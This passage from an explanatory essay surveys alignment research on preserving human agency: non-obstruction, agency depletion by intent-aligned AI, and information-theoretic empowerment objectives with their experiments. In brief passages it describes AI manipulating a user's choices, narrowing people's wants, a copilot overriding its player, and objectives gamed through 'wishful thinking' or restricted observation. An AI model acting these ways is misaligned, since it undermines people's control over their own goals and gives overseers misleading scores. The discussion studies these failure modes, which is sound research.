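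Simulated reflection has advantages. A simulated woman can try farming, fail, and start again without losing her savings, and nobody can bribe, rush or pressure her. When many real people deliberate together, the outcome depends partly on who is rich, who is well informed and who can hold out longest. Most philosophers who base morality on agreement appeal to what people would agree to under better conditions, and these inequalities are a reason to do so.

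The main trouble is that the actual people can't check the result. Democratic theorists face a smaller version of this problem when they ask whether a government should follow what citizens think now or what they would think if they were well informed. Informed opinion seems better, but a government that claims to know it can pass off its own views as the people's true interests. It is safer to inform the citizens and then ask them. Similarly, an AI can offer the woman a simulation as advice that she is free to ignore. But if the model is detailed enough to reflect as she would, running it may create a second woman who spends ten years on a farm so that the first can have her advice.

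### Leaving people no worse able to pursue their goals

An AI could also avoid predicting what people would conclude by making sure that it doesn't get in their way, whatever they conclude. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave this idea an exact form in 2020 and called it *non-obstruction*. Take a set S of goals that a person might have. For each goal P in S, suppose that she does what she would really do if she had that goal, with her actual abilities, and work out how well she would do by the standard of P. Call the result V(P). The AI is non-obstructive for S if

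V(P) with the AI on ≥ V(P) with the AI off, for every goal P in S.

With invented numbers for the farm, V can be the chance that the woman gets what she wants:

| Goal she might have | AI off | AI signs the lease | AI supplies and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease the fields, keep the house | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| Work the farm herself | 20% | 5% | 45% |
| Sell at a good price | 40% | 10% | 70% |

Signing the lease is the AI's best action if she wants to lease, but it leaves her worse off for either of the other two goals, so it fails the test. Turner describes such an AI as making the landscape of what people can attain "spiky". An AI that aims only to fill the world with paperclips makes it extremely spiky, and so does a dictator AI built on its designers' initial values. An AI that supplies what she needs and waits gives up some of the benefit of signing if she wants to lease, but it leaves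 her better off for every goal. It can do this without knowing her goal, because she knows it, or will, and acts on it.

The test also detects some manipulation. In Turner's example, someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she wanted at first. The AI has made her worse off under most of the preferences she could have had.

But Turner assumes that the person has a definite goal, which he says is unrealistic, and the woman doesn't have one yet. If the AI steers her towards farming before she wants anything in particular, it hasn't obstructed any goal of hers. So non-obstruction protects people's ability to act on their conclusions much better than it protects the way they reach them. The AI also needs to model how she would behave for each goal she might have, which may take nearly as much knowledge of her as predicting what she would conclude.

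The comparison with the AI being off causes other problems. If people were going to die anyway without the AI, an AI that killed them would pass. If people would respond to the AI being off by building another one just like it, the comparison becomes circular. Turner instead imagines people pursuing their goals by themselves for a limited time, such as a month. That seems reasonable for conceptual work, though someone has to choose the length of time. Passing also doesn't require much, since an AI that hid somewhere and did nothing would pass. Turner regarded non-obstruction as a weak form of alignment, and preferred an AI that makes people more able to pursue many different goals.

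### When following someone's intentions wears them down

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that it isn't safe for an AI to do what people intend, even if it is honest and never forces them. They define loss of agency as losing the power to control one's present and future goals, whether social, political or economic.

Researchers usually draw a diagram in which a person's intentions shape the AI's behaviour and nothing shapes those intentions. Mitelut and colleagues add arrows from the world, including the AI, back to what the person wants. The AI helps someone choose, her choice changes what she considers next time, and the AI learns from that. In their sketch of this loop, options drop out of consideration one after another until nearly all the probability is on a single choice.

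Suppose the woman asks the AI each morning what to do on the farm. It notices that she is happiest after jobs with the sheep and suggests more of them. She gets better at those and worse at everything else, so the suggestions become more accurate. After three years she runs a sheep farm and can't imagine growing barley, though nobody lied to her and she agreed to every step. This is the drift that Soares described when he argued with Christiano, though here it happens without any bad philosophy.

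Mitelut and colleagues add that an AI trying to satisfy many changing wants could end up narrowing them, because its task is easier if people want fewer things. They say that this happens by design rather than by accident, and doesn't require the AI to seek power. They also argue that people have evolved no protection against it, since someone can feel fully in control of a decision that something else largely caused.

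To test part of this, they simulated people interacting with AI systems that were truthful, non-coercive and aligned with the people's intentions. The systems recommended actions and learned from rewards by a standard method. Random early biases could grow in undesirable ways. When the AI could also affect what people valued, it changed their goals drastically, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

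These models are very simple. They show that the drift can happen, but we can learn little from them about how fast it would happen to real people. The claim that it happens by design also depends on what the AI is trying to satisfy. An AI that aims at whatever she will want later gains by making her later wants easy to satisfy. One that aims at what she wanted when they met gains nothing by changing her wants, but it may hold her to an old wish after she has genuinely changed her mind.

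They propose making the preservation of agency a separate objective, with a penalty for losing it, and suggest fixed limits on how far an AI may influence people's values. They reject the reply that a good reading of people's intentions would already include a wish to keep their agency, because people may come to intend things that reduce it. For the same reason, they think AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether people are still in control. But if the woman can't rely on her own sense of whether she is in control, she will also find it hard to tell whether the AI has judged correctly. In a footnote they go further, saying it is quite feasible that AI systems that chose people's goals for them would be safer and do more for their well-being than systems that followed the goals people chose.

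## How can human empowerment be written as an objective for a machine?

Mitelut and colleagues wanted AI systems to treat preserving people's agency as an objective of its own. Training an AI on that objective requires a number that the AI can estimate and try to increase. Turner's non-obstruction test doesn't provide one, because it compares the AI on with the AI off separately for each goal and gives only a pass or a fail. Most of the numbers that researchers have proposed go back to a 2005 idea about animals and robots. They differ mainly in their assumptions about whether a person uses her options perfectly, what she tends to do, and whether she has goals at all.

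### Influence in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one measure of how well placed any creature or robot is, so that designers wouldn't have to write a new one for every task. They were not trying to help people. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, strategy improved greatly once players noticed that having many moves available is good. But simply counting actions is misleading, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have several results.

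They therefore used information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study how much a noisy line can transmit. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, a measure in bits of how uncertain something is. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. Four equally likely rooms have 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one it is. For a state S that takes each value s with probability p(s), the formula is

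H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If A is what a person does and S is the state of the world afterwards, then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for somebody who knows A.

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a different room, and picks a door at random. An observer who didn't see which door she took is 2 bits uncertain about which room she is in. Learning which door it was removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between her choice of door and the room she ends up in is 2 bits. Now suppose that behind each door a chute drops her into one of the four rooms at random. Her choice no longer affects which room she ends up in, so the observer is still 2 bits uncertain after he learns which door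 she took, and the mutual information is 0.

The mutual information is also 0 if the doors work properly and she always takes the first one, although she could have gone to any of the four rooms. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could do, so they took the largest value over all the ways of choosing an action:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*, the most information that a sender can get through a line. Here the person's actions are the message and the later state of the world is what arrives, so the quantity is called *channel-capacity empowerment*. With four working doors it is 2 bits, which she reaches by choosing each door equally often, and with the chutes it is 0 whatever she does. Most real situations lie in between. If there are two doors, and each leads to the intended room nine times in ten and to the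 other room otherwise, her empowerment is 0.53 bits. When she chooses the doors equally often, an observer's uncertainty about which room she will end up in is 1 bit before learning which door she took and 0.47 bits afterwards, and the difference is 0.53 bits.

The measure also works over several steps, with A standing for a whole sequence of actions and S for the state after the last one. On an open grid where she can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares, she can reach 5 squares in one step, which is 2.3 bits. In two steps there are 25 sequences, but they lead to only 13 different squares, and sequences with the same effect count as one, so the measure is 3.7 bits.

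Whether two effects are the same depends on what researchers include in the state. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same effect if the state is only which page ends up open, but different effects if it includes what the reader feels in her hands. They defined the state as whatever the agent's own senses register. On that definition, an animal in a dark cave that can make a flash of light and see it has more empowerment than one that can't, even if the flash doesn't help it. Researchers who adapted the measure for helping people usually define the state as the condition of the world, or of the part they simulate, and they have to choose how finely to describe it.

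In *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that empowerment measures only potential influence. The way of choosing actions that maximizes the measure is used only to calculate it, and an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't act that way. So the woman has her 2 bits in the hallway even if three of the rooms would never interest her. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the same three researchers connect low empowerment with the psychologist Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness. He argued that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and that being stuck in such situations can harm their mental health. This is some reason to think that empowerment tracks something people care about, at least when it is near zero.

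The original definition also assumes that she chooses her whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas real people can respond to what they see along the way. Suppose a coin toss puts her in the left or the right room, and she can then cross over or stay. If she has to choose before the toss, she has no influence over where she ends up, but if she can look first, she can end up in whichever room she likes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a definition in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Its value is always at least as large as that of the original.

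### Four doors and a cheaper measure

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an assistant should increase the empowerment of the person it is helping. In their opening example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers her goal from how she moves wrongly guesses B and opens that door. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. If she can also stay where she is, opening B alone gives her two places to be, or 1 bit of empowerment, and opening both gives her three, or 1.58 bits.

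Opening the other two doors would add nothing, because door A is too small for her and door D leads to the same place as C. This makes sense, since an AI that found the woman with the farm a second buyer on the same terms as the first wouldn't have widened her choice. But the result depends on the doors being reliable. If C sometimes jams, opening D does add something, because she reaches that place more often with both open.

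To turn this into an objective for training, Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

reward = original reward + c × the person's empowerment

The original reward covers goals such as avoiding collisions, and the number c sets how much weight empowerment gets. The hard part is calculating the last term. If there are few enough states and actions to list, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the channel capacity. But the number of action sequences grows very fast with their length. Du and colleagues wanted to help people steer a simulated lunar lander with six possible control settings, which allow about 3.7 quadrillion sequences over twenty steps. The assistant had to learn while a person was playing, so they needed a much faster method.

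Du and colleagues adapted a shortcut from Salge and colleagues, who had simulated an agent acting from a given starting point and counted how many different end states it reached. Counting doesn't work for a lander, which never ends up in exactly the same position twice. Du and colleagues instead simulate random actions from the current state, ten times for the lander, and use the variance of the final positions as the score, so a wider spread scores higher. For a swinging pendulum, where the true empowerment was already known, the shortcut gave similar results, with the highest value when the pendulum balances upright.

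The variance is a rough substitute for channel capacity because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains when the actions are known. A skater who has lost her footing might slide almost anywhere, so her final positions vary a lot although she controls none of them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes noise is low and the same everywhere. Variance also measures distance instead of the number of alternatives. Somebody who can reach either of two spots a hundred metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 2,500, while somebody who can reach any of ten spots in a row, each a metre apart, has 3.3 bits and a variance of about 8. An assistant trained to increase variance would choose the first situation for them.

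### What the person actually does

Channel-capacity empowerment credits the woman with everything she could do if she used her options as well as possible. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximum and measure the influence of what she does in fact. At each moment t they take the mutual information between her action and the state at some random later time, usually soon and occasionally far ahead. Then they add up these amounts over time, counting later ones for less:

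effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ × I(her action at t; later state | state at t)

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the random later time is about ten steps ahead on average.

Their reason is partly practical, because an assistant can record how a person behaves but not how she would behave if she were far more skilful. They also want to help her reach the states she is trying to reach, rather than every possible state. Suppose the woman in the hallway uses two of the four doors, each half the time. Her channel-capacity empowerment is 2 bits, and the mutual information at that step is 1 bit. If a robot clears a fifth door that she never uses, her channel-capacity empowerment goes up but the mutual information stays the same.

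If she has thought it over and now always goes to the same room, anyone could predict her action, so it carries no information and she scores 0 at that step. By this measure, a person who has made up her mind has less influence than one who chooses at random. Myers and colleagues get a more reasonable result by considering a person who could have any of many different goals. They prove a link between effective empowerment and how well such a person achieves those goals, but only under strong assumptions.

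To estimate the quantity, the assistant has to know how much more likely a given future becomes once it knows what she did. The probability of a future is very hard to calculate when each state is a whole image. *Contrastive learning* avoids that calculation by training a neural network to match moments with their futures. The researchers take many moments from recordings, pair each with a state that followed a little later, and shuffle the later states. The network turns each moment into one list of numbers and each future into another, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. Training raises the scores of the true pairs relative to the false ones. If training works perfectly, the score is the logarithm of how many times more likely that future is after that moment than in general, plus a constant.

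Myers and colleagues learn two such scores. The network receives the state, the assistant's action and the person's action for the first score, but only the state and the assistant's action for the second. They then subtract the second score from the first.

An invented example from the farm shows why the subtraction works. Over all the recordings, the sheep are in the lower field 5% of the time. Given how things stand at noon, the chance that they will be there at one o'clock is 20%, but it is 60% if the woman opens the lower gate at noon. Leaving out the constants, the first score is log₂(60/5) = 3.58 and the second is log₂(20/5) = 2. The difference is log₂(60/20) = 1.58 bits. The 5% cancels, so the difference measures how much an observer learns about where the sheep will be from seeing her open the gate. Averaged over what she does and what follows, this difference is the mutual information.

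The assistant gets the difference as its reward and learns by trial and error to increase it, while the network keeps learning from the new recordings. The assistant doesn't need an estimate of what she wants or an explicit model of how the farm works, but it needs to see her actions, which Myers and colleagues admit could be hard in practice. The method also assumes that she and the assistant have the same information about the state. If the assistant can restrict what it observes, it may find a way to raise its reward without helping her.

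### Power as the ability to reach goals

The measures so far, which are in bits, give the same weight to influence over something a person will never care about and influence over where she lives. Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead, to try to carry over Sen's idea of capability. They published a first version in 2025 as *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and derived the measure more strictly in 2026.

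In their account a goal is a set of states in which the person would count it as achieved. "The fields are leased and I live in the house" is a goal that covers a great many states, since it doesn't matter who the tenant is or what colour the door is. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal she has. For each goal she might have, it asks how likely she would be to reach it if she had it, given how the AI will act and how people like her really behave, mistakes included. Heitzig and Potham call the answer C:

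- If she is already in one of the goal's states, C = 1.
- If everything has come to an end and she isn't, C = 0.
- Otherwise C = γ × (the average value of C one step later).

C is therefore a discounted chance of reaching the goal. If γ is 0.9 and she has an 80% chance of getting there in exactly three steps and no chance otherwise, then C is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58.

Heitzig and Potham justify this with six conditions on any measure of how well someone can attain a goal. It should depend only on the probabilities of what happens. It should be zero exactly when she has no chance of reaching the goal. It should be 1 when she has reached it and less than 1 before that, since goals can stop mattering while she waits. Its value now should depend only on the probabilities of its possible values one step later, and should rise smoothly when those improve. Finally, if two situations have the same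 chance of leading to some third state, the ranking of the two shouldn't depend on how good that third state is for the goal. More than one formula meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham use the simplest, which they acknowledge is a pragmatic choice.

The next step is to combine the C values for all the goals into one number, and here the conditions do settle the form:

| Condition | What it requires | What it contributes |
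|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the list of C values matters, not which goal has which value | All goals count alike |
| Monotonicity | Power rises smoothly whenever any C rises | Every goal counts for something |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no effect on which of them ranks higher | With the two rows above, a sum over goals |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with C = 0 changes nothing | The same sum, however long the list |
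| Reliability preference | Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | High values of C count more than in proportion |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying every C by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher | C raised to a fixed power, ζ, greater than 1 |
| Composition | Power over two unrelated matters is the sum of the power over each | The logarithm |

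Composition calls for a logarithm because options multiply. If the woman can choose among four crops and, quite separately, between two schools for her nephew, she has eight combinations, and log₂ 8 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 2. The result is *goal-attainment power*:

power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

with one term for each goal that she might have. If she can reach any one of k goals for certain, and discounting is left aside, this is log₂ k, the same as channel capacity. Two sure options give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit.

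If two coins replace the sure options, she may toss whichever she likes, but either coin gives her the farm on heads and the office on tails. Each goal then has C = ½ whatever she does. At ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = log₂ ½ = −1 bit. In their 2025 example, the coins seem to lead to four different results instead of the same two, so the sum has four terms of ¼ and power is 0 bits. Power is negative only in one-off examples like these. In the full theory, Heitzig and Potham require that some possible goal always includes the state she is in now, so at least one C equals 1 and power can't fall below 0.

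Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. When the woman decides completely among k results, her power is log₂ k. When pure chance decides, it is (1 − ζ) × log₂ k. If the first case is all power for her and the second all power for nature, it seems natural for the two scores to be equally far from zero on opposite sides, which happens only at ζ = 2. This is an argument from neatness, but the choice affects how situations compare. Suppose the woman gets the farm for certain whatever she does. One goal has C = 1 and the other has C = 0, so her power is 0 bits, one bit more than with the coins, although she decides nothing in either case and channel capacity is 0 for both. By choosing ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham have built in the view that a settled fate is better than a gamble, which some people share and others don't.

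The same preference affects the comparison that Turner's test made. With the invented chances for the woman's three possible goals, and no discounting, the scores are:

| | Lease, work, sell | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 50%, 20%, 40% | 0.14 bits | −1.15 bits |
| AI signs the lease | 95%, 5%, 10% | 0.14 bits | −0.13 bits |
| AI supplies and waits | 80%, 45%, 70% | 0.96 bits | 0.41 bits |

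Supplying what she needs and waiting scores best at both values of ζ, as a supporter of the process-based approach would hope. But at ζ = 2, signing the lease beats leaving her alone by a full bit, so an AI with only those two options would sign, even though signing ruins her chances for two of the three goals and fails Turner's test. The chances in each row add up to 110%, and signing scores higher only because its chances are more concentrated.

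In simple cases, goal-attainment power is closely related to channel-capacity empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that it is at least as large for a single choice by someone who never makes mistakes, when each result is a goal and ζ = 1. The two doors that work nine times in ten give 0.53 bits of channel capacity and log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of power, or 0.70 bits of power at ζ = 2. The proof does not hold for people who make mistakes, because mistakes lower goal-attainment power but don't change channel capacity.

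### How long a menu should be

Mistakes are what most clearly separate the two measures in practice. Suppose the AI can offer the woman a menu of any length k, and each option leads for certain to a different result, one of which she wants. Heitzig and Potham model her as *Boltzmann-rational*, a common assumption that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less when more is at stake. The chance that she picks the one she wants is

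C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she stops making mistakes. Every extra option is another chance to slip. Since each of the k possible goals has the same C, her power is log₂(k × C^ζ).

A longer menu raises k and lowers C. To find the best length, one sets the rate of gain equal to the rate of loss, which gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and so

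k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

Take β = 2 and ζ = 2 and ignore discounting. Then e^β is about 7.39 and the best length is about 6.4. The scores for three menus are:

| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Goal-attainment power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

Twenty options are barely better for her than two when measured by goal-attainment power. An AI that maximized channel capacity would still offer all twenty, and more if it could, because channel capacity is calculated for the best possible use of the menu. An AI that maximized effective empowerment would do the same, even though that measure describes how she really behaves. If her possible goals are equally likely, she picks each of the twenty options equally often, and since each pick settles the result, her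 action carries the full 4.32 bits. Nearly three in four of her picks are mistakes, but they don't lower this figure, because mutual information measures the connection between what she does and what happens, and a mistaken pick settles the result as reliably as a deliberate choice.

This is a good reason to prefer goal-attainment power as a measure of help. The advice is also sensitive to β, which somebody has to estimate. The formula gives a best menu length of 1.7 at β = 1 and 19 at β = 3, so the same woman could reasonably get two options or nineteen depending on how careful the AI thinks she is. At β = 2, raising ζ from 2 to 3 would cut her menu from six options to three.

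The formula also describes a flat list in which every wrong option is equally tempting, whereas real menus have an order and a structure. Suppose the AI sorts the twenty options into four groups of five, and the woman picks a group and then an option, with no way back. If the extra step is no burden to her, the same model of her mistakes gives her a 36% chance of getting what she wants, up from 28%. The score rises from 0.65 to 1.35 bits, which is higher than for the best flat menu. So an AI with this objective would have reasons to arrange what it offers as well as to limit it. Heitzig and Potham discuss a similar case, in which a robot has a few buttons that it can label with things it is prepared to do. It would choose labels that together serve as many of the person's possible goals as well as possible.

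### What the designers still have to provide

To calculate goal-attainment power, the AI first needs a *world model*, which describes the possible states of the world, what everyone can do in each state, and how likely each result is. Heitzig and Potham treat training such a model as a hard problem outside the scope of their theory. The calculation also includes the AI's own future behaviour. If the AI will always plough the fields when the woman wants to farm, her chance of farming is high, and she can score well while depending on it completely. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small probability that it will break down, which gives it a reason to leave her able to manage by herself.

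The objective also needs a set of possible goals, but nobody has to find out which of them a particular person holds. Heitzig and Potham hope that large language models, which have learned a lot about what people in general want, could provide the list without any data about that person. They also worry that a badly specified list, such as one with many slight variations of the same goal, could distort the result. Their 2026 version instead treats each single state of the world as a possible goal, so the list follows from the world model. In 2025 they had thought such goals too specific for complicated settings, and had warned that they cause problems when the same world is described in finer detail.

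Finally, the AI needs a model of how people act under every goal on the list. It must predict what the woman would do if she wanted to farm and if she wanted to sell, which is much the same knowledge that Turner's test required. In the 2025 version, a person acts partly from habit and partly as a Boltzmann-rational chooser, with fixed expectations about how others will behave. She also expects the AI to take the worst action that it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this last assumption because an AI that makes it can make her more capable by binding itself to a promise, not because people are really so suspicious.

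The AI can then estimate the woman's power now and in the states that its actions might lead to. Heitzig and Potham have it choose higher-scoring actions more often than lower-scoring ones, with an adjustable setting for how strongly it favors them, rather than always pick the one with the highest score. They do this because the measure will almost certainly leave out some aspects of power, which always maximizing the score could damage.

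The objective could also distort the AI's model of people. An AI that gets a higher score when people are more capable will calculate a higher score if its model overestimates how careful they are, and Heitzig and Potham name "wishful thinking" about human behaviour as a possible fault. In the menu example, an AI that raised its estimate of β from 2 to 3 would calculate that the woman's best menu gives her 2.4 bits instead of 1.1. It would offer her nineteen options, and she would usually pick the wrong one.

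## Do empowerment objectives help people in experiments?

In experiments on small tasks, assistants with empowerment objectives have freed a simulated person from behind heavy blocks, steadied a spacecraft in a video game, fetched ingredients for a simulated cook and finished lines of code. They usually did better than the assistants researchers compared them with. But in every task the person, real or simulated, already had a goal, so the results are mostly evidence about helping people carry out decisions they have already made.

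### Moving blocks without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues tested their idea on a grid, where a simulated person walks straight towards a goal that the assistant can't see. Heavy blocks, which the person can't move, close off the way, with either two around a corner of the grid or four around its centre. The assistant can push any block to a free square next to it.

The rival assistant used goal inference. It started with a list of possible goals and updated the probability of each after every step the person took. Du and colleagues varied the length of the list and whether it contained the true goal. They ran 100 trials and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the share of successes, with the average number of steps in brackets.

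| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment, estimated by the variance shortcut | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
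| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference works better than empowerment when its list of possible goals is short and correct. In the centre, the person needed about half as many steps with goal inference as with empowerment. With a long or wrong list, goal inference failed up to half the time, usually because the assistant had pushed a block onto the goal itself. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck until time ran out. The average step counts also make goal inference look slightly better than it is, because they leave out failed trials.

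A real person would probably have complained, and the assistant would have learned from one complaint what it could not learn by waiting a thousand steps. So this is a good test only of assistants that can watch people but not talk to them. Du and colleagues suggested combining the two methods, since an assistant that increases empowerment would move the block away at that point.

### Landing with a copilot

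Du and colleagues' study with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program can replace the player's commands. Its inputs are the lander's state and the player's last twenty commands, but not the location of the flags.

Du and colleagues trained two copilots. Both got a reward for landing in the right place, and one also got a small bonus for empowerment, estimated by the variance shortcut. They tested the copilots with simulated pilots first. One was a competent pilot that they had altered to give a wrong command 30% of the time. It landed 12% of the time alone, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the copilot that had the bonus. The bonus made no real difference for another pilot, which kept repeating its previous command.

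After 25 practice games, 20 people played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Some used the ordinary copilot first and some used it second, so that improvement with practice wouldn't favour either. On average they landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.0001).

Players' answers to a questionnaire were less clear. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also tended to feel more in control with it (4.7 against 3.6), which was the question closest to Du and colleagues' aim of increasing people's control. But after correcting for the seven questions asked, that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.175). Players commented that the copilot slowed and steadied the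 lander but left them less control over the side thrusters. It seems to have taken away some control that they used badly and made the lander easier to fly.

The bonus also worked only as a small addition to a reward for landing. When Du and colleagues gave it much more weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This makes sense because a lander in the air can still reach many places, and landing gives up all but one of them. But the player wanted to land. An AI with the same fault would keep the woman from ever selling her farm, in order to preserve her option to sell it later.

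### A simulated cook

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues made the grid harder by using up to ten blocks, and compared their effective empowerment with the variance shortcut. With two blocks, the methods ended up about equally good, although effective empowerment learned more slowly. With more blocks, the assistant using the shortcut did worse than one that moved at random, while the one using effective empowerment continued to help.

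They then moved to Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The assistant had only images of the kitchen to go on. The "person" was a program that had learned to imitate human play. They scored each pair by the reward it earned in the game, in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance shortcut | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
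| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment came first in all three kitchens and beat the random helper by 21% to 40%. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the rival methods were weak. Reward inference, which tries to estimate the reward the cook is playing for, did no better than random moves in two kitchens and much worse in the third. A score of 69.3 with a partner that presses buttons at random also suggests that the simulated cook could do a good deal alone.

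The assistant's behavior in the ring-shaped kitchen is more interesting than its score. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. A helper trained only to produce soup would probably have finished the fuller pot, but this assistant followed the cook's lead because its reward depended on how much the cook's actions affected what happened next.

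No real person took part, which Myers and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. A program that imitates recorded play doesn't get annoyed with its partner or change its plan because the partner is in the way, as a person might.

### Code that stops at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, first released in 2025) applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while somebody types. Much of any program is predictable from the text before it. A predictable keystroke gives an observer almost no new information about how the program will turn out, so it counts for little in effective empowerment. The researchers therefore wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the next words are hard to predict, on the assumption that the programmer has a decision to make there.

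To train it, they took a finished program and cut it off at some point. A language model then estimated how likely the rest was, one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They looked for the longest stretch that was still predictable enough:

largest i such that −log₂ p(next i tokens | code so far) < η

The left-hand side is the total surprise in bits, and η is a threshold the designers choose. They trained the assistant to write that stretch and then stop. The model that estimated predictability was given the code but not the problem it was meant to solve, so a step didn't count as predictable just because the task required it. The method needs neither human ratings nor tests of whether the code works.

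With invented probabilities, suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", the start of an instruction to repeat something:

| Next piece of the program | Chance, given what comes before | Chance of the whole stretch | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 97% | 97% | 0.04 bits |
| (n | 90% | 87% | 0.20 bits |
| ): | 97% | 85% | 0.24 bits |
| First word of what to repeat | 30% | 25% | 1.98 bits |

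In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η at 0.32, which means that the whole stretch must have at least an 80% chance. The assistant would finish the line and leave the programmer to say what should be repeated. In their study with people, they set η at 4 because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. That setting requires a chance of only about 6%, so even twelve tokens in a row that are each 80% likely would pass. The assistant would then go on into the part that the programmer was supposed to decide. The version that people tried therefore treats much more text as "obvious", and designers have to decide how much of a choice to leave open.

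The link to effective empowerment also holds in only one direction. Predictable text can't carry much information about the future, but unpredictable text may not either. For example, a programmer could call a variable "total" or "result" without changing what the program does, and the assistant may stop there as if the choice were important.

The opposite mistake is more worrying outside programming, because some predictable choices matter a lot. If an AI were 97% sure that the woman would sell her farm, it would draw up the sale under the same rule. Ellis and colleagues' assistant can't do much harm this way, because a programmer sees each suggestion and can ignore it or reject it with a keystroke.

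### Did it help the simulated programmer?

For most of the evaluation, another language model played the programmer. In each of up to fifty rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues used 554 competition problems and counted a success when the program passed every test. They tested two models as programmers (Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) and three smaller ones as assistants. One comparison assistant had been trained to copy the next twenty tokens the programmer wrote, and another had no extra training.

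| Programmer | Assistant model | Trained to empower | Trained to copy | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

The assistant trained to empower did best in every row. Ellis and colleagues reported in 2025 that its average gain over an assistant trained by copying was 192%, or nearly three times as many successes. That average is too high for these rows, where the gains over copying run from 31% to 191% and average about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The 192% is very close to the gain in the best row, so it may describe that row.

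The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* in its version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps the main results of the study with people but omits the 192% and an earlier claim of 38% fewer suggestions. Authors cut abstracts for many reasons, so this isn't a retraction, but a doubling is the safer summary of the simulated results.

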